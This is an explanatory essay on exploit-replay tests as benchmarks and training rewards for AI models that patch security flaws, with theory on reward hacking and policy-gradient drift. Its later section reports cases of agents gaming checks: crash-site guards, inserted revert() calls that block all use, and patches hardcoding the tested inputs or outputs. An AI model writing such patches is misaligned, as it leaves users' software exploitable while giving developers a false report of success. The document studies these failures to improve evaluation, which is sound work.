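# Exploit-blocking tests as a reward and a score for code models that repair security flaws

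## What an exploit-blocking test checks, and how it becomes a score or a reward

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its developers never intended, such as leak data or run the attacker's code. A patch is an edit to the source code that should remove the flaw. People find vulnerabilities faster than they fix them. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database published 40,009 new entries in 2024, 38% more than the year before. Each entry has an identifier that begins with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and people in the field call the vulnerabilities themselves CVEs. The backlog is one reason researchers now use large language models to repair vulnerabilities. They either ask a model for a patch directly or run it as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps.

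Patches for a security flaw are convenient to judge because whoever reported the flaw often has an input that triggers it. Exploit replay means running that input against the patched program and accepting the patch if the input no longer triggers the flaw.

### A buffer overflow, patched twice

The C function below comes from Meta's announcement of AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for automated repair of C and C++ programs.

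```c
void process_input(const char *input) {
    char buffer[8];
    strcpy(buffer, input);
    printf("Processed: %s\n", buffer);
}
```

The buffer has room for eight bytes. `strcpy` copies the input into it, up to and including the zero byte that marks the end of a C string, without checking whether the input fits. A seven-letter word fits, with one byte left for the terminator. Anything longer overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which can include the address where execution should resume when the function returns. An attacker who controls that address can take control of the program.

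Suppose a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many semi-random inputs until one makes it misbehave, finds the flaw by sending a string of 64 A's. That string is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers a particular vulnerability. Some papers call it a proof of vulnerability (PoV). Fuzzers produce many PoCs. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, had found more than 12,000 bugs by September 2024.

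A PoC is only useful if somebody can tell that it worked. A string of sixty-four letters will probably crash the program, but with eight letters the program writes only one byte too far and may carry on normally. Developers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and produce a report when a memory or similar error occurs. The report gives the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it.

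Meta's own fix replaces the copy with a bounded one:

```c
    strncpy(buffer, input, sizeof(buffer) - 1);
    buffer[sizeof(buffer) - 1] = '\0';
```

The function now copies at most seven characters and adds the terminator itself, so no input of any length can overflow the buffer. Compare an edit that leaves `strcpy` in place and puts a check in front of it:

```c
    if (strlen(input) > 32)
        return;
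    strcpy(buffer, input);
```

The 64 letters no longer reach the copy, and the sanitizer reports no error when the fuzzer's input runs again. Twenty letters still overflow the buffer. This second patch is an overfitted fix, meaning it blocks the exploit used to check it but leaves the same flaw reachable by other inputs.

In this toy function, the program crashes on the line that contains the mistake. In real programs, the crash often happens elsewhere, and it may be far from the root cause, the faulty logic that makes the harmful state possible. Zhang and colleagues describe an overflow in Kamailio, an open-source telephony server, where the developers repaired a function that does not appear in the sanitizer's call chain. A model that works from the crash report alone can easily put a guard where the program crashes and miss the root cause.

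### The replay rule

Write *P* for the program, *P<sub>p</sub>* for the program with patch *p* applied, *e* for the known exploit and *T* for the program's existing tests. Let flaw(*Q*, *e*) be 1 if running program *Q* on *e* shows the flaw, and 0 if it does not. For a memory error, "shows the flaw" means a sanitizer report. For a flaw such as command injection, it means that the attacker's command ran. The rule is then

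$$\text{accept}(p)=1 \iff \text{flaw}(P_p,e)=0 \ \text{ and every test in } T \text{ passes on } P_p .$$

The comparison makes sense only if flaw(*P*, *e*) = 1, so benchmark builders first confirm that the exploit works on the unpatched program. For their 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, Wei and colleagues also required that the PoC no longer trigger the flaw after the developers' fix. They took the functional tests from the code around each patched file.

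Many evaluations drop the second half of the rule. Zhang and colleagues accept a patch if the program compiles and the original exploit no longer triggers the bug, and they call such a patch plausible. The term now covers any patch that passes the checks it was given, correct or not. When Wei and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the vulnerable function and asked for a fix, 53 of its 230 patches stopped the PoC, but only 41 of those also passed the functional tests. The other 12 broke something that the project's own tests cover. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 58 patches stopped the PoC and 52 of those also passed the functional tests.

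### The same rule as a score and as a reward

To turn the rule into a score, a benchmark uses a fixed set of vulnerable programs, each with its exploit. An agent submits one patch for each program, a harness applies the rule, and the agent's score is the share of patches accepted. Zhang and colleagues compared systems this way on 588 OSS-Fuzz bugs. Their security agent CodeRover-S, running on GPT-4o, produced plausible patches for a little over half of the bugs, and Agentless, a general coding system, did so for 30.9%. Developers also use such scores to show that a training method works. For example, *CyberForge* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, went from 8.7% to 16.7% on SEC-bench, a benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities, after training on the work of a stronger model.

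When used as a reward, the rule decides which attempts a model learns from. The simpler method is supervised fine-tuning on filtered examples. A strong "teacher" model attempts many tasks, the developers keep the attempts that pass the check, and the student model learns to imitate them step by step. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes fine-tuning on long teacher attempts as the dominant way to teach open software agents how to investigate a problem. *AuraForge* (2026) applies the filter to a related task, writing new features without introducing vulnerabilities. Its developers kept only attempts that passed both functional and security tests, which left 3,753 from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 2,218 from DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. To help the teachers pass more often, they added a description of the vulnerability to some requests and removed it before training.

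Reinforcement learning uses the verdict more directly. The model writes patches, a grader (the program, tests or judge that turns a patch into a score or reward) scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring patches more likely. The simplest reward is 1 if the patch passes every check and 0 otherwise. A nearly complete patch therefore gets 0, and the model has to happen upon complete solutions before it can learn from them. *BoostAPR* (2026), a training method for repairing ordinary bugs, describes this sparse feedback as a key challenge, and its reinforcement learning stage uses two learned reward models.

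*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on Xiaomi's open-weight model, states that a grader must be accurate, deterministic and efficient. Xiaomi trained the model to do the reverse of repair, writing an input that triggers a described bug. The developers tried using language models as judges, but the judges gave the same input different verdicts on different runs. They instead compared the crash with the error type and crash location in a stored sanitizer report. Running an exploit in a container is attractive for training repair models for the same reasons.

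Training for vulnerability repair has been slow to adopt exploit-blocking tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed work up to the end of 2025 and found that reinforcement learning for vulnerability repair relied mostly on similarity to a reference fix or on learned judges, because executable checks were scarce or weak. A typical example is SeCuRepair, from *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), whose reward is computed without running any code. Meta suggested in its AutoPatchBench announcement that developers could use the tooling around its patch generator, which reruns the crashing input, as a reward signal. A wrong patch that passes the test does more damage in training than on a leaderboard because, as *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026)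 points out, the model is then rewarded for the wrong behaviour, a failure known as reward hacking.

### Why researchers turned to replay

For years, researchers usually judged an automated security fix by comparing its text with the developers' own fix, called the reference patch or gold patch. VulRepair, an early system, mainly reported the share of its fixes that exactly matched the developers'. Later work used CodeBLEU, a looser measure that counts shared runs of tokens and also compares the syntax and data flow of two pieces of code.

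Most security fixes are small, so the vulnerable code already closely resembles the fixed code. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, took 203 vulnerable C and C++ functions and submitted each one unchanged as its own "fix". These copies averaged 0.775 on CodeBLEU, while the three models in the study, all small and some years old, scored between 0.46 and 0.68. A stronger model might well score higher than the copies, but CodeBLEU is a poor measure of repair if unchanged code averages 0.775. Nepal and colleagues also tried scoring only the edited lines, which reduces the copies' score to zero. On that measure, replacing the whole function body with `return 0` still averaged 0.222, within the models' range of 0.21 to 0.28.

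Zhang and colleagues compared text similarity with exploit replay as ways to judge patches. To favor the similarity measure, they chose 124 bugs whose official fix was a single edit inside one function and told the agent which function to change. Of the 111 patches that compiled, 86 stopped the exploit and 25 did not. Mean CodeBLEU, which measured similarity to the official fix, was 0.873 for the patches that stopped the exploit and 0.878 for those that did not. The correlation between similarity and success was −0.008. The comparison is limited because replay also defined success, but it does show that a patch can look almost exactly like the developers' fix and still let the known attack through.

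A similarity score can also penalize a correct patch, because there is usually more than one right way to fix a flaw. The example function could just as well refuse long strings as shorten them. On SEC-bench, the agent in *AgenticRepair* (2026) submitted 298 patches. None was identical to its reference patch, and the overlap in changed lines averaged about 12%. A similarity score would mark down nearly all of these patches without evidence that they were wrong.

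The other simple check is whether the program still works. The weakest version tests only whether the code compiles. When Nepal and colleagues fed compiler errors back to a small model for three rounds, its compile rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, partly because some outputs deleted the function or replaced it with a placeholder. Passing the project's tests is much better evidence, but those tests mostly cover what the program should do for ordinary users, so a vulnerability can remain in the code for years while every test passes.

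*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing patches against working attacks, because that is the evidence security engineers trust. It says earlier benchmarks overstated what models could do because they validated patches with unit tests or a minimal trigger. Human developers also write incomplete fixes, and the paper gives the example of PyYAML, a widely used Python library, where one such fix left a path to code execution that needed a second CVE.

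Their benchmark counts a repair only if the original exploit stops working. They started from 449 CVEs in Python projects, searched about 2,500 web links for usable attack code, and ended with 23 CVEs from 2017 to 2024. Each model received the vulnerable source files and had to find the flaw and write the patch. The harness then ran the same exploit in two containers that were identical except that only one had the patch. Of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired the most, with 5 of 23 (21.7%). DeepSeek R1 repaired four, and four models repaired none. The average was about 7%.

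That result is early, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones tested. The best agents now come close to a perfect replay score on some benchmarks. The test also had only 23 cases, so a 95% interval around the winner's score runs from roughly 10% to 42%. First and second place differ by a single CVE. Part of the shortfall was unrelated to security, because some models wrote patch files too malformed for the harness to apply.

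When Wang and colleagues ran the models inside SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, DeepSeek V3 rose from 3 repairs to 6, the best result in the paper. They found that the model favoured filtering the input over changing the program's logic. This blocked the exploits, but they concede that it may not always fix the root cause. The benchmark has no functional tests, so under its rule a patch that stopped the library from loading would also count as a repair. They call a failed exploit "necessary, not sufficient" and recommend static analysis and fuzzing before anyone accepts a model's patch.

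### Three outcomes

The example function shows what replay can and cannot separate. Add a third patch, which refuses any input longer than three characters, and run all three on the same inputs:

| Input | Bounded copy | Refuse above 32 characters | Refuse above 3 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 letters A (the known exploit) | safe | safe | safe |
| 20 letters A | safe | overflow | safe |
| "report" | printed | printed | nothing printed |

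Replay covers the first row, where the patches are indistinguishable. A functional test may cover the third, if a developer happened to write one with a word of four to seven letters. Neither replay nor functional tests cover the second row. *P2Patch* (2026) points out that a PoC demonstrates one failing execution and doesn't test the other payloads, encodings or entry points that a fix should block. Testing those requires held-out exploits, which are attacks on the same flaw that the repairing model never saw and that are used only for scoring.

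The bounded copy is a correct fix because it closes the flaw for every input and leaves legitimate use alone. The limit of 32 is the overfitted fix. The limit of three is a behaviour-breaking fix, which closes the flaw by making the program reject or mishandle legitimate input. Passing either of the last two is a false acceptance, and failing the bounded copy because it differs from the reference patch is a false rejection. A patch can also be both overfitted and behaviour-breaking. For example, a patch that refused every input beginning with the letter A would stop the known exploit, but it would also reject the word "Apple" and let 64 letters B through.

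## The theoretical argument that selecting on one exploit favours narrow fixes

Every correct fix blocks the known exploit, but some incorrect fixes block it too, as the three patches to the example function showed. A developer who keeps every patch that passes replay therefore keeps a mixture of correct and incorrect fixes.

The claim that selecting on one exploit favours narrow fixes also requires that whatever writes the patches produces narrow ones at least as readily as correct ones. This is plausible, because a model can add a guard at the crash site without understanding how the bad value arose. But it is an empirical premise, and how much harm it does to use exploit replay as a score or a reward depends on it.

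### The same problem in ordinary program repair

Researchers working on ordinary bugs ran into this problem around 2015, using tools without language models. These "generate-and-validate" systems took a buggy program and its tests, at least one of which failed, then tried many small edits and accepted any that made every test pass. GenProg, the best known, recombined promising edits by genetic search, and its developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in C programs. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), papers of that period mostly counted patches that passed the tests and seldom checked whether the patched program did what its developers intended.

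In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches of GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. GenProg had a correct patch for 2 of the 105 defects, partly because the test scripts were careless. Some accepted any run that ended with exit code 0, whatever the program had printed. Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or inserting an early return. Some of the plausible patches introduced new buffer overflows. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the three earlier tools.

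Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and with extra tests that exposed each bad patch, and it produced no patches. They suggest that the correct patches may lie outside the set of edits GenProg can make. They also suggest that the genetic search had almost no guidance, because most defects came with a single failing test. The unpatched program already passed every other test, so no patch could score between the unpatched program and a full pass. A learning algorithm has the same problem when a vulnerability comes with only one PoC.

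Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured overfitting more directly. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory C course. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one, mostly machine-generated, that covered every branch of a reference solution. The repair tools used the first suite, and Smith and colleagues scored the accepted patches on the second. The median accepted patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. Patches got worse when the tools received only part of the first suite. Students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. The reference solutions are 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages are weak evidence about large software. The design is still useful, because a held-out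 exploit can test a security patch in the way the second suite tested these patches.

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) counted the patches available to such tools. They ran two stronger tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 of the same 105 defects, leaving out 36 that had turned out to be deliberate changes to the software. For 45 of the 69, none of the search spaces they tried contained a correct patch. Where correct patches existed, there was usually only one, and typically hundreds to a thousand times as many patches passed every test. For the programming language php, whose test suite has ten times as many tests as any other in the set, only tens of times as many did. Allowing more kinds of edit added correct patches for more defects to the search space, but the tools often found correct patches for fewer defects, because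 testing the extra candidates took time and wrong patches that passed came up first.

These counts do not carry over directly to a language model, which does not try edits at random. Prophet ranks its candidates by features learned from past human fixes. Its basic search space held a correct patch for 19 defects, and for 15 of those the first patch to pass was correct. Even if wrong patches outnumber the right one a thousand to one, a model that has learned from a great deal of human code may still write the right one most of the time. The effect of selection therefore depends on how often the model writes each type of patch.

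*Smart Contract Repair* (2019) applies the same distinction to security repair tools whose only description of the intended behaviour is a set of tests, assertions or known vulnerabilities. It also reports a manual check of which plausible patches were correct.

### Filtering a batch of patches

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes a correct fix 30% of the time, an overfitted fix 50% of the time and a patch that fails replay the remaining 20%. A developer samples 1,000 patches as training material and keeps those that pass replay. That leaves 800 patches, of which 300 (37.5%) are correct.

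Now add a held-out exploit that catches 60% of the overfitted fixes. It removes 300 of the 500, which leaves 500 patches in all, and the 300 correct ones now make up 60%. In general, if the model writes correct fixes with frequency *c* and overfitted fixes with frequency *o*, and the extra check catches a share *d* of the overfitted ones, then

$$\text{correct share of accepted patches}=\frac{c}{c+(1-d)\,o}.$$

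Replay alone is the case *d* = 0. For 90% of the accepted patches to be correct, the held-out exploits would have to catch more than 93% of the overfitted fixes. The weak check does much less harm with a better model. If 60% of the model's patches are correct and 10% are overfitted, 86% of the patches accepted by replay alone are correct.

Held-out exploits don't catch fixes that break the program's behaviour. If 100 of the 500 bad patches do this, the held-out exploit catches 60% of the other 400, and 54% of the remaining patches are correct.

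A student model that imitated the replay-filtered set perfectly would write correct fixes 37.5% of the time, up from 30%, because the filter has removed the patches that failed. The ratio of correct to overfitted fixes is still three to five, and further rounds of sampling and filtering would not change it. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that repeated fine-tuning on a model's own reward-weighted output converges to the best action. The proof assumes a single best action. Under replay, correct and overfitted fixes tie for best, so the theorem does not guarantee that the model ends up with the correct ones.

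### When a reward counts as hackable

The same arithmetic can make a leaderboard misleading. If agent A has the shares above, it scores 80% under replay. An agent B that writes correct fixes 60% of the time, overfitted ones 10% and failing ones 30% scores 70%. Agent A ranks first although B correctly repairs twice as many flaws. Scores are also hard to compare across papers. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, warn that one benchmark name can cover different benchmark variants, numbers of attempts and strengths of checks.

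Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this kind of reversal a formal definition. A policy is whatever chooses the actions, here a model that writes patches with certain probabilities. Let *J*<sub>1</sub> be a policy's average true reward and *J*<sub>2</sub> its average reward under the proxy, the measure that stands in for the true one. The two rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies *π* and *π′* with

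$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Agents A and B are such a pair, since A has 0.3 against 0.6 on correctness and 0.8 against 0.7 on replay.

Their main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not change this. For a finite set of policies, however, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

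The repair example shows both results. Suppose one policy always writes a correct fix, a second always writes an overfitted fix, and a third always fails. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and their replay rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Replay gives the first two policies the same reward and ranks the second above the third, but it never reverses the true order of any pair, so it is unhackable on this set. The reversal appears once a policy can mix types, as agents A and B do, and as language models do because they sample their output.

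Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal between any two policies, even ones that training would never reach. They also stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, here the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if optimizing it can produce a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy's. In the example, the replay verdict correlates with correctness at about 0.33 across the model's patches. A model that wrote only overfitted fixes would get a perfect replay score and a true reward of zero, so replay is hackable in this sense too.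 The student trained on filtered patches is not hacking, because its share of correct fixes rose from 30% to 37.5%, although most of its patches are still wrong.

### Reinforcement learning on the same numbers

In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, the learner keeps a number *θ<sub>i</sub>* for each patch type *i* and writes that type with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* proportional to the exponential of *θ<sub>i</sub>*. This is a softmax policy. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for type *i*, the mean reward *J* is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>* over all types. Policy-gradient training changes each *θ<sub>i</sub>* in the direction that raises *J*. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give that direction as *p<sub>i</sub>*(*r<sub>i</sub>* − *J*). The logarithm of the ratio *p<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>*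 is just *θ<sub>i</sub>* − *θ<sub>j</sub>*, so it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-J)-p_j(r_j-J).$$

Let *i* be the correct fixes and *j* the overfitted ones. Under replay both earn 1 and failing patches earn 0, so *J* = 0.8. The drift is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.04, so correct fixes become less likely relative to overfitted ones even though both earn the same reward. With the held-out exploit, the average reward for an overfitted fix falls to 0.4 and *J* falls to 0.5. The drift becomes 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × (−0.1) = +0.20, which favours correct fixes.

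The negative drift comes from the factor *p<sub>i</sub>*. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives how much a single sample moves the learner. Each rewarded patch raises its own type's number in proportion to 1 − *p*, so a rarer type gets a larger push each time it is sampled, here 0.7 for a correct fix against 0.5 for an overfitted one. The more common type still gains more on average, because it is sampled more often and each of its successes pushes the rarer type down.

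Solving the equations forward from the starting mixture, with replay as the only reward, gives the following course.

| Share passing replay | Correct | Overfitted | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% (start) | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 87.1% | 30.8% | 56.3% | 12.9% |
| 98.0% | 24.5% | 73.5% | 2.0% |
| 99.0% | 20.8% | 78.2% | 1.0% |

The pass rate climbs throughout. The share of correct fixes rises a little at first, as the model produces fewer failing patches, and then falls below its starting value. This is reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it. Skalse and colleagues describe a sharper version of this pattern in earlier experiments, where true and proxy reward rose together until the true reward collapsed. Here the decline also slows, because the updates shrink along with the share of failing patches.

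Replay does not itself favour narrow fixes in this calculation. If 50% of fixes are initially correct and 30% overfitted, the same reward gives a drift of +0.04. Training amplifies whichever type started out more common, but this depends on the algorithm. A variant called natural policy gradient drops the factor *p<sub>i</sub>*, so two types with equal reward keep their ratio, as they do under filtering.

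The calculation treats each type of patch as a single action, which can change the result. Suppose the model's correct fixes are all one standard patch that it writes 30% of the time, while its overfitted fixes are fifty different patches at 1% each. If training reinforced each patch separately, the correct patch would gain on each overfitted one at a rate of 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 0.2 = +0.058. A real network shares parameters across patches, so rewarding one guard at a crash site presumably makes similar guards more likely. The real outcome should therefore lie somewhere between treating each type as one action and treating each patch separately.

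The +0.20 figure is based on the assumption that the held-out exploit catches a random 60% of overfitted fixes. It may instead always catch some kinds of guard and always miss others. The kinds it misses, 20% of all patches, would then earn full reward. Correct fixes would still gain on them, but at only +0.05, and only because correct fixes make up a larger share of patches, 30%.

### Edit size and token limits

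Correct and overfitted fixes rarely get the same reward in practice, because developers add other terms to it. *BoostAPR*, for example, trains its reward models on a target that penalises larger edits more, up to a cap, to encourage minimal patches. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, but in security repair a guard at the crash site can be shorter than a change to the faulty logic behind it, so the penalty can favour the narrow fix.

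If training begins from the favourable start of 50% correct and 30% overfitted fixes, and the longer correct fix earns 0.9 while the guard earns 1, the mean reward is 0.75 and both terms of the drift equal 0.075. The correct fixes then no longer benefit from having started out more common. With a slightly larger penalty, the overfitted fixes gain on the correct ones from the first step. In the long run, any fixed difference in reward decides the outcome. Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to the best-rewarded action, which is now the guard, from any starting point that gives that action some probability.

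Convergence can be slow, though, and depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A learner that starts with the best action at 5% and the second-best at 1% converges quickly. With those two probabilities swapped, the second-best action at first gains on the best, at a rate of 0.029 by the formula above. A check that only slightly lowers the reward for a common narrow fix may therefore fail to displace it within a real training run.

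A token limit can work like a penalty on correct fixes. An agent that traces a bad value back through several files uses more tokens than one that puts a guard on the crashing line, and a run that hits the limit gets no reward. If a fifth of the attempts that would have ended in a correct fix run out of tokens, the drift in the original example goes from −0.04 to about −0.11. The limit can also penalize narrow fixes, when the correct fix is one changed line and the narrow one is a long list of special cases.

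The formulas do not determine whether a current model writes more overfitted fixes than correct ones, and the direction of the drift depends on this. Researchers have to measure the shares of each by rescoring accepted patches with stricter checks.

### Why security is harder than ordinary bugs

For an ordinary bug, what matters is how often users run into what is left of it. Write *D*(*x*) for the probability that a user supplies input *x*, and bad(*x*) for 1 if the patched program still misbehaves on *x* and 0 otherwise. The remaining harm is then roughly the average

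$$\sum_x D(x)\,\text{bad}(x),$$

and a patch that fails on rare inputs is nearly as good as a correct one. An attacker looks for a single *x* with bad(*x*) = 1, and one is enough.

The 32-character limit in the earlier example still lets strings of 8 to 32 characters overflow the buffer. If one in 100,000 ordinary strings has such a length, users trigger the bug about ten times in a million calls. If the bug had no security consequences, a maintainer could reasonably consider it almost fixed. But an attacker only has to send twenty letters, and if the project is open source, the attacker can read in the patch that strings of up to 32 characters are accepted.

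Scores that average over test inputs are therefore less informative for security patches. A patch that passes 75% of held-out tests, like the median patch in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, may leave a student's program mostly working, but a security flaw is still open if the patch stops only three attacks out of four. The 60% in the worked example has the same weakness, because it covers only exploits that somebody thought to write, and an attacker will look for others.

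Security flaws can be easier to test for than ordinary bugs. A new test for an ordinary bug needs a known correct output, which Smith and colleagues identify as an obstacle to generating tests automatically. A sanitizer can report a memory error on any input, so a developer can test a patched program on thousands of new inputs without knowing the correct outputs. This does not help with flaws that a sanitizer cannot detect, such as a missing permission check, and it does not reveal whether a patch has broken legitimate use.

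Repair systems can also use other information to narrow the choice of patches. ClearView, a system from the same period as GenProg, observes a program's normal runs, learns conditions that always hold in them, and enforces those conditions when an attack would violate them. Long and Rinard report that it patched nine of the ten security vulnerabilities in its evaluation after trying at most three candidates for each, but Qi and colleagues describe only "at least 4" of those patches as correct.

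## How a patch can pass the exploit test without repairing the flaw: recorded cases

Researchers have published real examples of overfitted fixes and of other patches that passed a check they should have failed. They chose most of these examples because they illustrate the problem well, and some come from models that researchers had instructed to cheat. The examples show what a grader can accept, but not how often agents write such patches.

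### A guard where the program crashes

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch for CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. The flaw makes mruby read memory outside the intended region.

mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the source code into bytecode, and a virtual machine executes the bytecode. The two have to agree on how a call passes its arguments. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered slot that the virtual machine can read. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine looks at the argument count to work out which layout to expect.

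The flaw is in how the compiler handles assignments such as `s[i, j] = v`, which Ruby treats as a method call with `v` as the last argument. When the brackets also contain a keyword argument, the keyword argument and the assigned value take up two places, so the compiler has to start packing arguments into an array at 13 ordinary arguments (13 + 2 = 15). The compiler sets a limit of 13 for this case, but the later check that decides whether to pack uses 14, the limit for assignments without a keyword argument. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler therefore leaves them unpacked. The virtual machine treats a count of 15 as meaning that the arguments are in an array, so it follows a register holding an ordinary value as if it pointed to one.

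The developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check that the value is an array, in the virtual machine at the point of the crash. The agent had little reason to look elsewhere, because the compiler had finished before the crash and the sanitizer report's call chain therefore contains only virtual machine functions.

The agent's patch passes replay because the known exploit assigns to part of a string, and that assignment no longer causes a bad read. The patch fails on two other inputs. The first is a similar assignment to part of an array. mruby reads those arguments through a different routine, which the agent did not change, so the out-of-bounds read still happens. The second is a string assignment whose first argument is an array. This input passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks the array as if it were the whole argument list,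 so the method computes its answer from the wrong arguments. Since nothing crashes, a grader that looked only for sanitizer reports would miss this even with a held-out exploit. Catching it would require comparing the output with that of a correctly patched program.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports the same pattern in patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious CVEs. The models often covered only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile guards that satisfied the tests. The researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities whose complete fix needed changes in several files, functions or code paths, where a single guard is most likely to be incomplete.

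### Rejecting input that the program should handle

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two endpoints. It can count through numbers or through characters, so it first has to decide which kind of list the caller wants. It does this with numeric type codes: 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, explain how this went wrong. If at least one endpoint had a code of 6 or more, PHP ran the following test to send mixed inputs to the numeric branch:

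```c
if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
```

The check in PHP's `range()` was meant to catch any case where one endpoint was not a string. It added the type codes of the two endpoints and tested whether the sum was less than 12. The call `range(9.9, '0')` triggers the bug. The float has code 5, and `range()` internally uses code 7 for a one-digit string such as `'0'`, which could mean either a character or a number. The sum is 12, so the check missed the float, and PHP treated it as a string and crashed.

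The developers replaced the sum with two separate comparisons, so that the mixed input goes to the numeric branch as intended. The repair system put a type check just before the string access, for each endpoint:

```c
if (Z_TYPE_P(user_start) != IS_STRING) {
    zend_argument_value_error(1, "must be a string");
```

This patch does close the flaw, since a number can no longer reach the code that reads strings. It is a behaviour-breaking fix, because the call that used to crash was legitimate. The developers' new test runs `range(9.9, '0')` and expects ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, but with the generated patch the call raises an error.

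The input that shows this patch is wrong is therefore practically the exploit itself. Replaying the exploit checks only that PHP no longer crashes, so the patch passes whether PHP returns an error message or the correct list. PHP's existing tests also passed. Adding more exploits would not reveal the problem either, because the patch blocks them all. The developers' test runs the exploit and checks for the correct output, a type of test that Yu and colleagues call PoC<sup>+</sup>.

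Some agents have written a much cruder version of the same patch. *CyberChainBench* (2026) is a benchmark of vulnerable smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. In an earlier design, a patch earned its reward as soon as the original attack failed. Agents responded by putting `revert()` at the start of the vulnerable function, which cancels every call to it, including those of ordinary customers. The developers of the benchmark changed the reward to

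$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{exploit blocked}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{normal transactions pass}],$$

where the second factor requires all the contract's historical legitimate transactions to succeed on the patched version. Almost any legitimate call exposes a function that always fails. The PHP patch is harder to catch this way, because a record of past successful calls would not contain a call that used to crash.

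A patch can also reject valid inputs while letting some malicious ones through. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, a summary of the study by Mierczuk and colleagues, mentions patches that relied on denylists, which block only the inputs they list, and others that rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones.

### Matching the tested values

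In the extreme case, a denylist contains only the inputs in the test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes such a patch for a task in SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of general software tasks. The task involves a command-line flag named `--untrusted-args`, which tells a program to treat the arguments it receives as untrusted. The patch rejects only the two arguments that appear in the tests.

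The audit does not name the program, but qutebrowser, a keyboard-driven web browser, has a flag with the same name. According to Debian's *CVE-2021-41146*, the browser's Windows installer registered it to open a special type of web address. A crafted address could make the browser run its own commands, such as `:spawn` or `:debug-pyeval`, which could in turn run arbitrary code. The qutebrowser project's advisory lists Outlook Desktop as one application through which such an address could arrive. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.4.0 and added the flag to harden Linux systems against similar problems.

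If the audited program is qutebrowser, the patch looks like a security feature but blocks only the two arguments it lists, and any other hostile argument would still get through. The patch would pass an exploit test that used either listed argument, or a suite of two exploits that used both.

A model wrote this patch under instructions to pass the tests without solving the task. The same attack on other tasks produced a query rewriter that consists of a table of the 16 tested queries. An earlier round on an older benchmark produced a patch to Django, a Python web framework, that returns the literal text `memoryview` for every `memoryview` object, because the test happened to expect those bytes.

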